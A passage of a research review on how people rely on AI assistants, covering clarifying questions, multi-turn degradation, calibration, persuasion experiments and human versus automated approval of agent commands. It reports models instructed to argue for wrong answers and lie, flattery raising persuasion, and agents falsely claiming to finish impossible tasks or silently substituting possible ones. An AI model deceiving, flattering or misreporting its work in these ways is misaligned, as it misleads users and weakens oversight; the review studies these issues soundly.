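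A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. Regret is the worst loss the safest plan can have if the agent doesn't know the fact. It is zero when the same plan is best either way.

In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, but the records listed 11:40. The regret for this fact was 0.35. Vehicle 2 also had an unrecorded deadline, but the regret for that deadline was zero because it did not change the best plan. The two facts sound equally important, so the agent has to reason about the plan to choose which one to ask about. The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. Once the agent knew all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline fell to 0.007.

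GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models tested, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of the tasks. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received every fact at the start, so it could solve the problems but did not gather enough information. The three models that regularly asked questions obtained 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not matter. On a set of 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and obtained only 37% of the facts that mattered.

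The test is harder than ordinary work in one respect, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. A colleague asked "Any other constraints?" would probably mention the early return, but the operator gives no useful reply.

### Simulated users and fixed readings

Most of these tests use a program to play the user, and such programs tend to give more information than people do. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7% of replies.

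The same agent did worse with simulated users than with people on its first plans, but slightly better after revisions. When a program played the operator, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable, compared with 32.9% when a person did. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. A simulated user may make it easier for an agent to recover from a mistake without improving its first attempt.

Tests with simulated users also cannot show how clarifying questions affect the way people check an assistant's answers. In *Is That Clear?*, by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but accepted more wrong answers.

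The researchers also chose a single reading of each test instruction to count as correct. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may sometimes count an agent's defensible action as wrong. In real work, a user who writes "old branches" may not have decided whether that means three months or a year, and a question from the assistant could help them decide.

Stating an assumption can also be a good response to ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts replies to vague research requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. When the task is a report, a stated assumption works like a read-back, because the user can send the report back if the assumption is wrong. When the task is a deletion, stating the assumption helps only if the agent does so before acting.

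### Instructions spread over several messages

People often supply missing details in later messages, and the assistant has to combine them with what came before. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A language model playing the user then reveals the other details, at most one per message. The conversation ends when the assistant gives the right answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

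Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the split one. The average proportional drop across models and tasks was 39%. On two tasks that resemble operational work, GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 for writing database queries and from 94.7 to 62.9 for calling software functions. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

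Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per model to separate ability from consistency. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but one good conversation gave a user little assurance about the next.

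The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes. Restating every detail at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 93.0 when given the full instruction from the start. For these models, starting again with a complete instruction would have been better than continuing to correct a conversation that had gone wrong.

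Laban and Hayashi think their results understate the problem, because real users may never supply all the details. But real users don't usually reveal one fact at a time. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in just two pieces, which partly addresses this concern.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found the effect in systems that look up documents before answering. These systems were generally less accurate and less reliable when a question was spread over a conversation, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. For some retrieval methods, combining the conversation into a single request removed the loss completely.

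In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is not directly comparable with the one in split instructions. GPT-5 was much steadier in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants can still use evidence from earlier in a long conversation. It gave correct answers based on the right evidence at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases, while several open models got much worse. The 39% figure is for models from 2025 and earlier, so it may not hold for current assistants.

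### What assistants report about their confidence and work

A user who can't check every answer might rely on the assistant's stated confidence. To test this, researchers ask for a percentage with each answer and compare it with the share of answers that are right. If an assistant gives 90% for each of 100 answers and 70 are right, its stated confidence is 20 points too high. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 test by OpenAI researchers, every model asked for a percentage was right less often than its percentages indicated.

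As with trust, confidence that is accurate on average may still not show the user which answers to check. *MIRAGE* takes the simpler approach of looking for cases in which a model claims it can answer, then fails to give a correct, supported answer. On its index of such cases, GPT-5 scored 0.11 or below throughout the conversation.

An agent also has to report what it has done. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes impossible phone tasks, such as switching an app to a black theme it doesn't offer. The agent should explain that the theme isn't available, and claiming to have made the change counts as a critical failure. *AgentHabit* (2026) has a category for agents that silently change an impossible request into a possible one. Users may find this harder to notice than a false claim, because the agent has produced a real result.

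## Experiments on taking advice from a conversational assistant

An assistant's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone accepts it. To find out when people do, researchers give participants questions with known answers, let them consult an assistant, and see whether they change their minds. The participants are mostly students or online volunteers with little at stake, so applying the results to operational work takes some care.

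### Learning whom to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people adjust how much they rely on an assistant as they use it. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right.

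Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and always against the participant's own answer in the fifth. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

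The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Fifth question | Advice | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
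| 3 | 420 students, across four rows | The right answer they were surest of | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | | | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | | | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | | | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | 386 online participants, across two rows | One they were sure of, rightly or wrongly | Conversation with GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
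| 4 | | | Conversation with another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, some people were close to guessing and would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues put the probability of switching by chance at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence averaged about 0.2, so chance alone would produce about 40% switching. That would account for much of the 61% who followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times. Without feedback, though, the advisor's record made no difference.

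Experiment 3, a harder test, randomly assigned people to get feedback or no feedback, and the advisor had to talk them out of a correct answer that they held with 95% confidence on average. Chance explains only about 3% of switching. With feedback, 67% gave in to an advisor that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance and so isn't evidence that people prefer a bad advisor. Without feedback, then, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how often people gave in to the advisor.

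The 67% who abandoned a correct answer over-relied on the advisor, but it is less clear that they over-trusted it. If a participant initially treats every level of advisor accuracy as equally likely, then after the advisor gets four out of four answers right, a standard result in probability puts the chance that its next answer is right at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. The participant has also just learned that two of their own four answers were wrong, although they were confident in all four. Following the advisor was therefore reasonable, even though its next answer was wrong.

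### Why a bad record went unnoticed

People without feedback did notice some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the advisor disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had received only wrong advice were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The lag equation assumes that people adjust once they can see how a machine behaves, but these participants apparently also needed someone to confirm what they saw.

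Participants' trust in an advisor also did not match how much they relied on it. In experiment 2, they rated the always-right advisor as less often mistaken than the others, but followed all three equally. In experiment 1, participants who had received feedback rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice on a question they were unsure of. They thought it was about equally likely that the advisor was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

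Earlier studies of advice from people had found some learning without feedback. In one that Jones and colleagues cite, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and an advisor who placed the US constitution in 1450 would have been obviously wrong. When there are only two answers to choose from, people can't see how far off the advisor is. Operational work involves both kinds of question. A plant operator may know at once that a reported temperature is impossible, but "the local copy" and "the server copy" look equally plausible to someone who has forgotten which is which.

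### Why trust started high

In experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. The share was 90% after four confirmed right answers, though the increase could be due to chance, and 55% when GPT-5 had been right only half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high, and that wrong answers lower it more than right answers raise it.

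Belief in AI cannot fully explain the high starting rate. The one-line hints in experiment 3 were labeled "The LLM Assistant says", yet only about 30% of people who disagreed with the first hint followed it, compared with 61% to 74% in conversations with feedback. The model's explanations seem to account for much of the high starting rate. Participants also had no strong feelings about canoes and rocks, and the neutral word "advisor" gave them no reason to expect a debate.

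Some of the results fit this conclusion less well. In experiment 3, people who saw the advisor proved right four times were more likely to follow it than people who got no feedback on the same advisor (67% against 38%). With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The starting figure of 83% in experiment 4 is also inflated, because most of the first conversations were about true claims, while half of the final ones were about false claims. When Jones and colleagues compared groups with the same mix, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. A confirmed record can evidently increase trust, at least when people are confident enough to resist at first. Feedback may also have worked partly by showing participants their own mistakes and so lowering their self-confidence.

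### Human advisors

Across all five conversations in experiment 4, participants ended up with GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time and with a human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported what the participant already believed. When the advisor and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisors. A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive but made no clear difference for human advisors.

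The human advisors were other participants, who had no special knowledge and had to argue against their own original answer about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The comparison shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive than a stranger defending an assigned answer, but not that an operator would prefer it to an experienced colleague.

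Participants could often tell when human advisors were wrong, possibly because the advisors' arguments were weak. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if people argue badly for claims they don't understand, while a language model argues for them fluently.

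The label on advice may matter less than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to ask. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but consulted AI more, because it was always available and would not judge them. One said of the teaching assistants, "I don't want to bother them". A junior technician on a night shift might well feel the same about waking a senior engineer. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people can come to rely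 more on an AI assistant without trusting it more.

### What persuasive conversations had in common

Jones and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label 3,563 conversations for 14 features of what the advisor and the participant said. Its labels agreed with human coders' labels about as well as the coders agreed with each other. When the researchers analysed the features together, flattery and misleading statements (true statements that point towards the wrong answer) were the two features of the advisor's messages associated with success. However, the coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

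Considered on its own, flattery was associated with about 1.55 times the odds of success. For an advisor that would otherwise succeed half the time, this would mean succeeding about 61% of the time. Advisors might flatter people who were already persuaded, so Jones and colleagues also looked only at the advisor's first message, controlling for how much the participant had objected in their own first message. Flattery still predicted success. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and GPT-5 was very persuasive while flattering participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

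Advice failed more often when the advisor acknowledged the participant's view, as in "I get why you'd think that", or appealed to authority. Neither association held once the analysis controlled for the other features. Advisors probably did both most when the participant was already resisting.

Confident wording may matter too. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders and counted several kinds of words in their messages. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the humans did, and persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement. When the researchers considered all the features they tested together, only this one still accounted for part of Claude's advantage. Word counts ignore context, however, so these words could be a proxy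 for some other quality of the text.

### What models know and what people think they know

An assistant's wording can create too much confidence even when no one has instructed it to mislead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 online participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Users normally see only the model's text, not these probabilities.

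The researchers measured two gaps. The first, the calibration gap, is about whether confidence matches accuracy. They grouped answers by how confident people were in them and averaged the size of the mismatch across the groups. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The model's own confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

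The second, the discrimination gap, concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 50%. The three models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

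Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them discriminate. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of explanations from GPT-3.5 and two other models. GPT-3.5's explanations had median lengths of 9, 34 and 115 words, and the shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence rose with each increase in length. But people's discrimination scores were 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference too small to count as evidence that length either helped or hurt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the text shallowly and treated length as a sign of quality.

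Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize two possible causes in how the models produce text, but did not test either. Training on raters' preferences may encourage long explanations, because people tend to prefer detailed answers. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce whatever text best supports it.

The calibration gap probably looks larger here than it would in normal use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of them and PaLM 2, a Google model, on 50%. Someone who correctly expected a model to do well on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own lack of knowledge may, since most participants couldn't answer the questions themselves. They agreed with the model in 82% of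 multiple-choice responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### Repeated use with money at stake

Participants in the study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues had more reason to be careful. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with Claude or with one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

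People working alone scored 70%. They scored 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved scores in the same directions but less, to 78% and 62%. The payments evidently did not protect people from bad advice, although most still rejected Claude's wrong answers.

Claude's influence started about 13 points above that of the human persuaders and fell by about one point per question as the quiz went on. The fall came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where agreement dropped by about 1.6 points each time. People agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite its arguments, down from 72.6%. People who resisted a human persuader in this way showed no such change.

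This looks like learning from one's own knowledge, which participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues failed to do. Payment may have encouraged people to keep track. The quiz was also easier, so quiz takers were better able to judge their advisor. The decline is modest, though, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. At 1.6 points per question, a user would need about six wrong answers to become ten points less likely to accept the next one. That is too slow to help someone whose assistant makes one serious mistake a month.

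### Would professionals do better?

These experiments probably overstate how much people over-rely on assistants at work. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard, forbade participants to look anything up and paid them nothing for accuracy. An engineer can check advice by opening a log, trying a command on a test system or asking a colleague, and faces the consequences if it is wrong. The advisors in the study also defended wrong answers by any available means, whereas most of an ordinary assistant's mistakes are accidental.

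Knowledge should help too. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who were right and 90% confident gave in about 60% of the time, compared with 82% for those who were right but only 50% confident. The design also removed a clue that professionals normally have. Participants had been wrong on half of the questions they discussed in the first four conversations, so they couldn't judge an advisor's quality by whether it disagreed with them. An experienced administrator's firm beliefs about her own servers are usually correct, so she has reason to doubt an assistant that keeps contradicting them.

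Evidence from medicine partly supports this optimism. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, and answered each one again after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. The assistant's wrong answers were mistakes the model had actually made. Physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and the assistant was right, and kept their answer 65% of the time when they were right and the assistant was wrong.

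But holding firm 65% of the time means giving up a correct answer in roughly one case out of three. Physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Looking for support was a sensible use of professional judgement, since the assistant was right far more often when its sources backed up its answer, but it didn't protect physicians when a wrong answer came with a convincing citation.

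Training in AI may not be enough either. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice.

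Experience seems to protect people from bad AI advice only gradually. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the supposed AI was wrong, much closer to the novices' result than to the most experienced readers'. Among the students tested by Jones and colleagues, those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Enjoyment of effortful thinking predicted resistance better than self-rated expertise did. Undergraduates' self-rated expertise is a poor proxy for years of operational experience, so this is only weak evidence that expertise fails to protect professionals.

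Professionals also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, and in those cases they resemble the participants who were unsure. How well they learn from experience then depends on the feedback the task provides. A database query with a syntax error fails at once, so the user soon learns how often the assistant gets syntax wrong. When the assistant gives a plausible but wrong plant average, however, nothing alerts the user to the error.

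## Experiments on operational tasks

Quiz questions leave out much of what makes operational work hard. An operator may have to find the relevant data, carry out a long series of steps, or watch several processes at once, with little time to decide whether the AI assistant is right. A few recent experiments put people in these situations, although most use simulated equipment or invented data.

### Asking an assistant or reading a dashboard

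Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared two ways of getting at factory data. They recruited 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries, most of them responsible for production. Of these, 64 used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, and 70 used a dashboard. Both drew on the same year of simulated machine records. Everyone did three tasks in the same order:

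- Easy: find the day in May on which the factory consumed the most.
- Medium: choose the cutting machine on which an automatic power-down feature would have the greatest impact, and a second choice, after comparing how long machines sit idle and how much energy they draw.
- Hard: assign three specialist crews to three machines from different families, using measures such as downtime, cycle time and faulty parts.

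The researchers scored each task's complexity by counting the pieces of information that each step needs and adding twice the number of links between steps. The scores were 3, 9 and 31. After each task, participants rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

| Task | Chatbot's workload advantage | Accuracy, chatbot and dashboard | Time, chatbot and dashboard |
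|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.74 | 93% and 86% | 81 s and 118 s |
| Medium | 0.91 | 87% and 83% | 209 s and 181 s |
| Hard | 0.78 | 47% and 50% | 380 s and 339 s |

The workload figures are differences on the statistical model's scale, roughly in standard deviations. Accuracy is the share of available marks earned, so 47% does not mean that 47% of people chose the best machines.

Chatbot users found all three tasks less demanding than dashboard users did, but this advantage more than halved between the easy task and the hard one. They were also about a third faster on the easy task. Dashboard users were faster on the other two, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all tasks, accuracy averaged 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, a difference that could also be due to chance. But the chatbot's accuracy relative to the dashboard did fall with difficulty, by 10.9 percentage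 points from the easy task to the hard one.

Figliè and colleagues explain the pattern with cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991. The theory holds that people solve a problem best when the form of the information matches the mental work the problem requires. To find one day in May, a manager needs a single value, which the chatbot finds. To assign three crews, the manager has to weigh many machines on many measures. A chatbot gives this information one answer at a time, so the manager has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard shows many of the figures together.Keeping the figures on the screen also makes it easier to check a choice against them.

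According to the original theory, a chart should suit the easy task because the highest value stands out at a glance, but the chatbot did better. The researchers suggest that a newcomer can type a question immediately but has to learn where things are on a dashboard. Because the tasks came in a fixed order, the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of complexity. Dashboard users had practised on two other tasks before they reached the hard one, and practice alone could have narrowed the gap with the chatbot.

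The medium task also contained an underspecified instruction, because "greatest impact" leaves open how to weigh idle time against idle energy. The researchers gave them equal weight and acknowledge that other answers could be reasonable. If a chatbot chose a different weighting, its user could lose marks without knowing there had been a choice. The experiment can't show how often managers and chatbots misunderstand each other in practice, partly because 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted some of the researchers' wording into the chat.

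Participants also rated how likely they would be to act solely on information from the interface. The two groups did not reliably differ, even though the chatbot took less effort to use. Chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to act once they had verified the information with another analytical tool (a difference of 0.51 on the model's scale). These ratings are stated intentions, and Figliè and colleagues did not count how often people accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, so the results don't measure over-reliance.

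The chatbot may have helped most the managers who were least able to check its answers. Among managers who rated their own data skills lowest, chatbot users scored about 12 points higher than dashboard users. However, the researchers' preplanned comparison did not confirm that data skills mattered. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. One of the researchers has a senior role at Zerynth, the company whose analytics platform inspired parts of the dashboard.

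### Approving an agent's commands

The managers could only read data, so a mistake could not change anything until someone acted on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to approve an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

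Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check that reviews actions in a person's place blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives a rough estimate of how quickly people stop reading, which theory leaves open. But each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If testers who approve everything also get through more prompts, the catch rate would fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention declined.

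Suppose an agent produces 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates in the experiment, the expected results are:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person, early in a session | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Automated check | 8.9 | 1.1 |

If each catch is independent of the others, the average person has a 23% chance of stopping none of the ten dangerous commands. The automated check does far better but still has a 69% chance of letting at least one through, and one may be enough to cause a deletion that nobody can reverse. The person's figures may be optimistic, because dangerous commands are much rarer here than in the experiment, and people tend to watch less closely for rare faults.

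The other 9,990 prompts also matter, because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check would have blocked in this experiment, so nobody can calculate d′ for either. If the check wrongly blocked 1% of safe commands, it would produce about 100 false alarms alongside nine correct blocks. At 0.1%, nearly half of its blocks would be correct.

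Having a person review whatever the check allowed would have added very little in this experiment. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, and the two together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people review a few selected actions more carefully than they review prompts late in a long series, but the experiment did not test this.

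There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to real work. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to support making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a study environment where approving a bad command could not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real codebase. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The gap is still large, since people working on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the automated check.

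The result also applies better to obvious dangers than to misunderstandings such as the deletion of old branches, where the user is a better judge than any software of what the instruction meant. Human review could help more in such cases, if the user reads the prompt.

### Following a procedure with wrong steps

An assistant can also guide a person through physical work, as Clarissa did for astronauts. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) studied what happens when some of the guidance is wrong. Eighteen participants operated a "juice mixer", a laboratory rig with vessels, pumps and sensors that imitates an industrial machine. They wore an augmented-reality headset that showed a chat window with a language-model assistant next to a manual that was always correct.

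Participants carried out three procedures. In the first, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. Participants could catch the errors by examining the equipment or comparing the instructions with the manual. In the other two procedures, the assistant's guidance was accurate.

Eleven of the 18 participants (61%) followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. As a group, the participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%), even though the relevant manual page was on display.

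The errors damaged trust, but probably by less than the main comparison suggests. After the first procedure, participants rated their trust at an average of 2.63 out of 5, compared with 3.51 among 18 people who used an accurate assistant in an earlier experiment with the same equipment. The difference is large (0.95 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.76). But the two experiments had different participants, and average trust before the work began was already lower in the group that met errors, at 3.08 compared with 3.48. That initial gap of 0.61 standard deviations could be due to chance. Trust then fell by 0.45 points in the group that met errors and rose by 0.03 in the other, so the errors plausibly account for a little over half of the final gap.

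Trust did not recover during the next two procedures, although the assistant made no more mistakes. The lag equation predicts some recovery once performance improves. Two short procedures may have been too few to show a recovery, or people may regain trust more slowly than they lose it.

Participants who trusted the assistant more after the first procedure had also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Rejc concludes that higher trust makes people more vulnerable to over-reliance. However, participants gave these ratings after encountering the errors, so the correlation could also be explained by people who missed a mistake having no reason to lower their trust. Before the work began, average trust was only slightly higher among people who went on to follow wrong instructions (3.14) than among those who followed none (2.98). It then fell to 2.92 in the first group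 and 2.17 in the second. This pattern fits the alternative explanation better, although with so few participants the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

The headset also tracked where participants looked. Those with higher trust spent more time on the chat window and less on the manual. But time spent on the manual was barely correlated with how many wrong instructions people followed (−0.10). Some participants may have looked at the correct page without comparing it with the assistant's instructions. Rejc also counted cases in which people checked the manual and followed the wrong instruction anyway.

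### Trust and use under a heavy workload

Experienced operators may decide whether to use automation for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators who averaged 2,188 flight hours. The automation did not converse. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand over any of these tasks to the automation on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

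Aviators who generally trusted automation more gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither general trust nor the ratings predicted how long aviators used the automation. The aviators used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

How often aviators used the automation depended on the type of task. Out of 68 trials, they chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Their average workload rating was higher when they accepted a suggestion to use the automation (20.8) than when they ignored one (15.9).

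The aviators may have been sensible to use 70% and 90% reliable automation equally, though this looks like poor calibration. A person doing four tasks at once might do one of them worse than automation that is right 70% of the time. Scores rose by 1.06 points for every additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on. The aviators did not report a lower workload when they used it more, perhaps because they were still watching it.

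The sample is too small to show that trust is irrelevant. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The trials were also short, which gave the aviators little chance to notice how reliable the automation was.

### Trained professionals with a language model

The best evidence on trained people using a language-model assistant comes from medicine. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate with the assistant's help, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Nearly half of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after their residency. They answered fixed questions and could not converse with the assistant, so the experiment shows how professionals judge its answers but not how they work with it.

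These physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61 cases) than by accepting bad advice (17 cases). They rejected good advice especially often when none of the cited sources seemed to support it, following it in only 17 of 50 such cases. A general warning to be more sceptical could therefore have made them less accurate.

Under-reliance also seems to explain an earlier result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access missed most of the possible benefit.

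Written cases leave out the pressure of live work. Most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested a voice assistant that made suggestions during a consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real consultations. Software did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes, since a few copied errors would barely change the notes as a whole.

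Evidence on trained operators is more limited outside medicine. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) is a case study, with no comparison group, of 105 network engineers who used a chatbot to help build and run a large demonstration network. The chatbot could run commands on the network's devices. Engineers gave positive ratings to 68.1% of the responses they evaluated, and 85.1% of the chatbot's commands ran without syntax errors. A command without syntax errors can still shut down the wrong connection, and neither figure shows how often engineers accepted commands that did the wrong thing.

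### Where the experiments agree and disagree

Three of the experiments measured how often people accepted something wrong:

| Experiment | People | Wrong output accepted | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 86% | One clearly dangerous command each |
| Rejc | 18 laboratory participants | 39% | Three wrong instructions each |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | 35% | 48 cases in which the physician was right at first |

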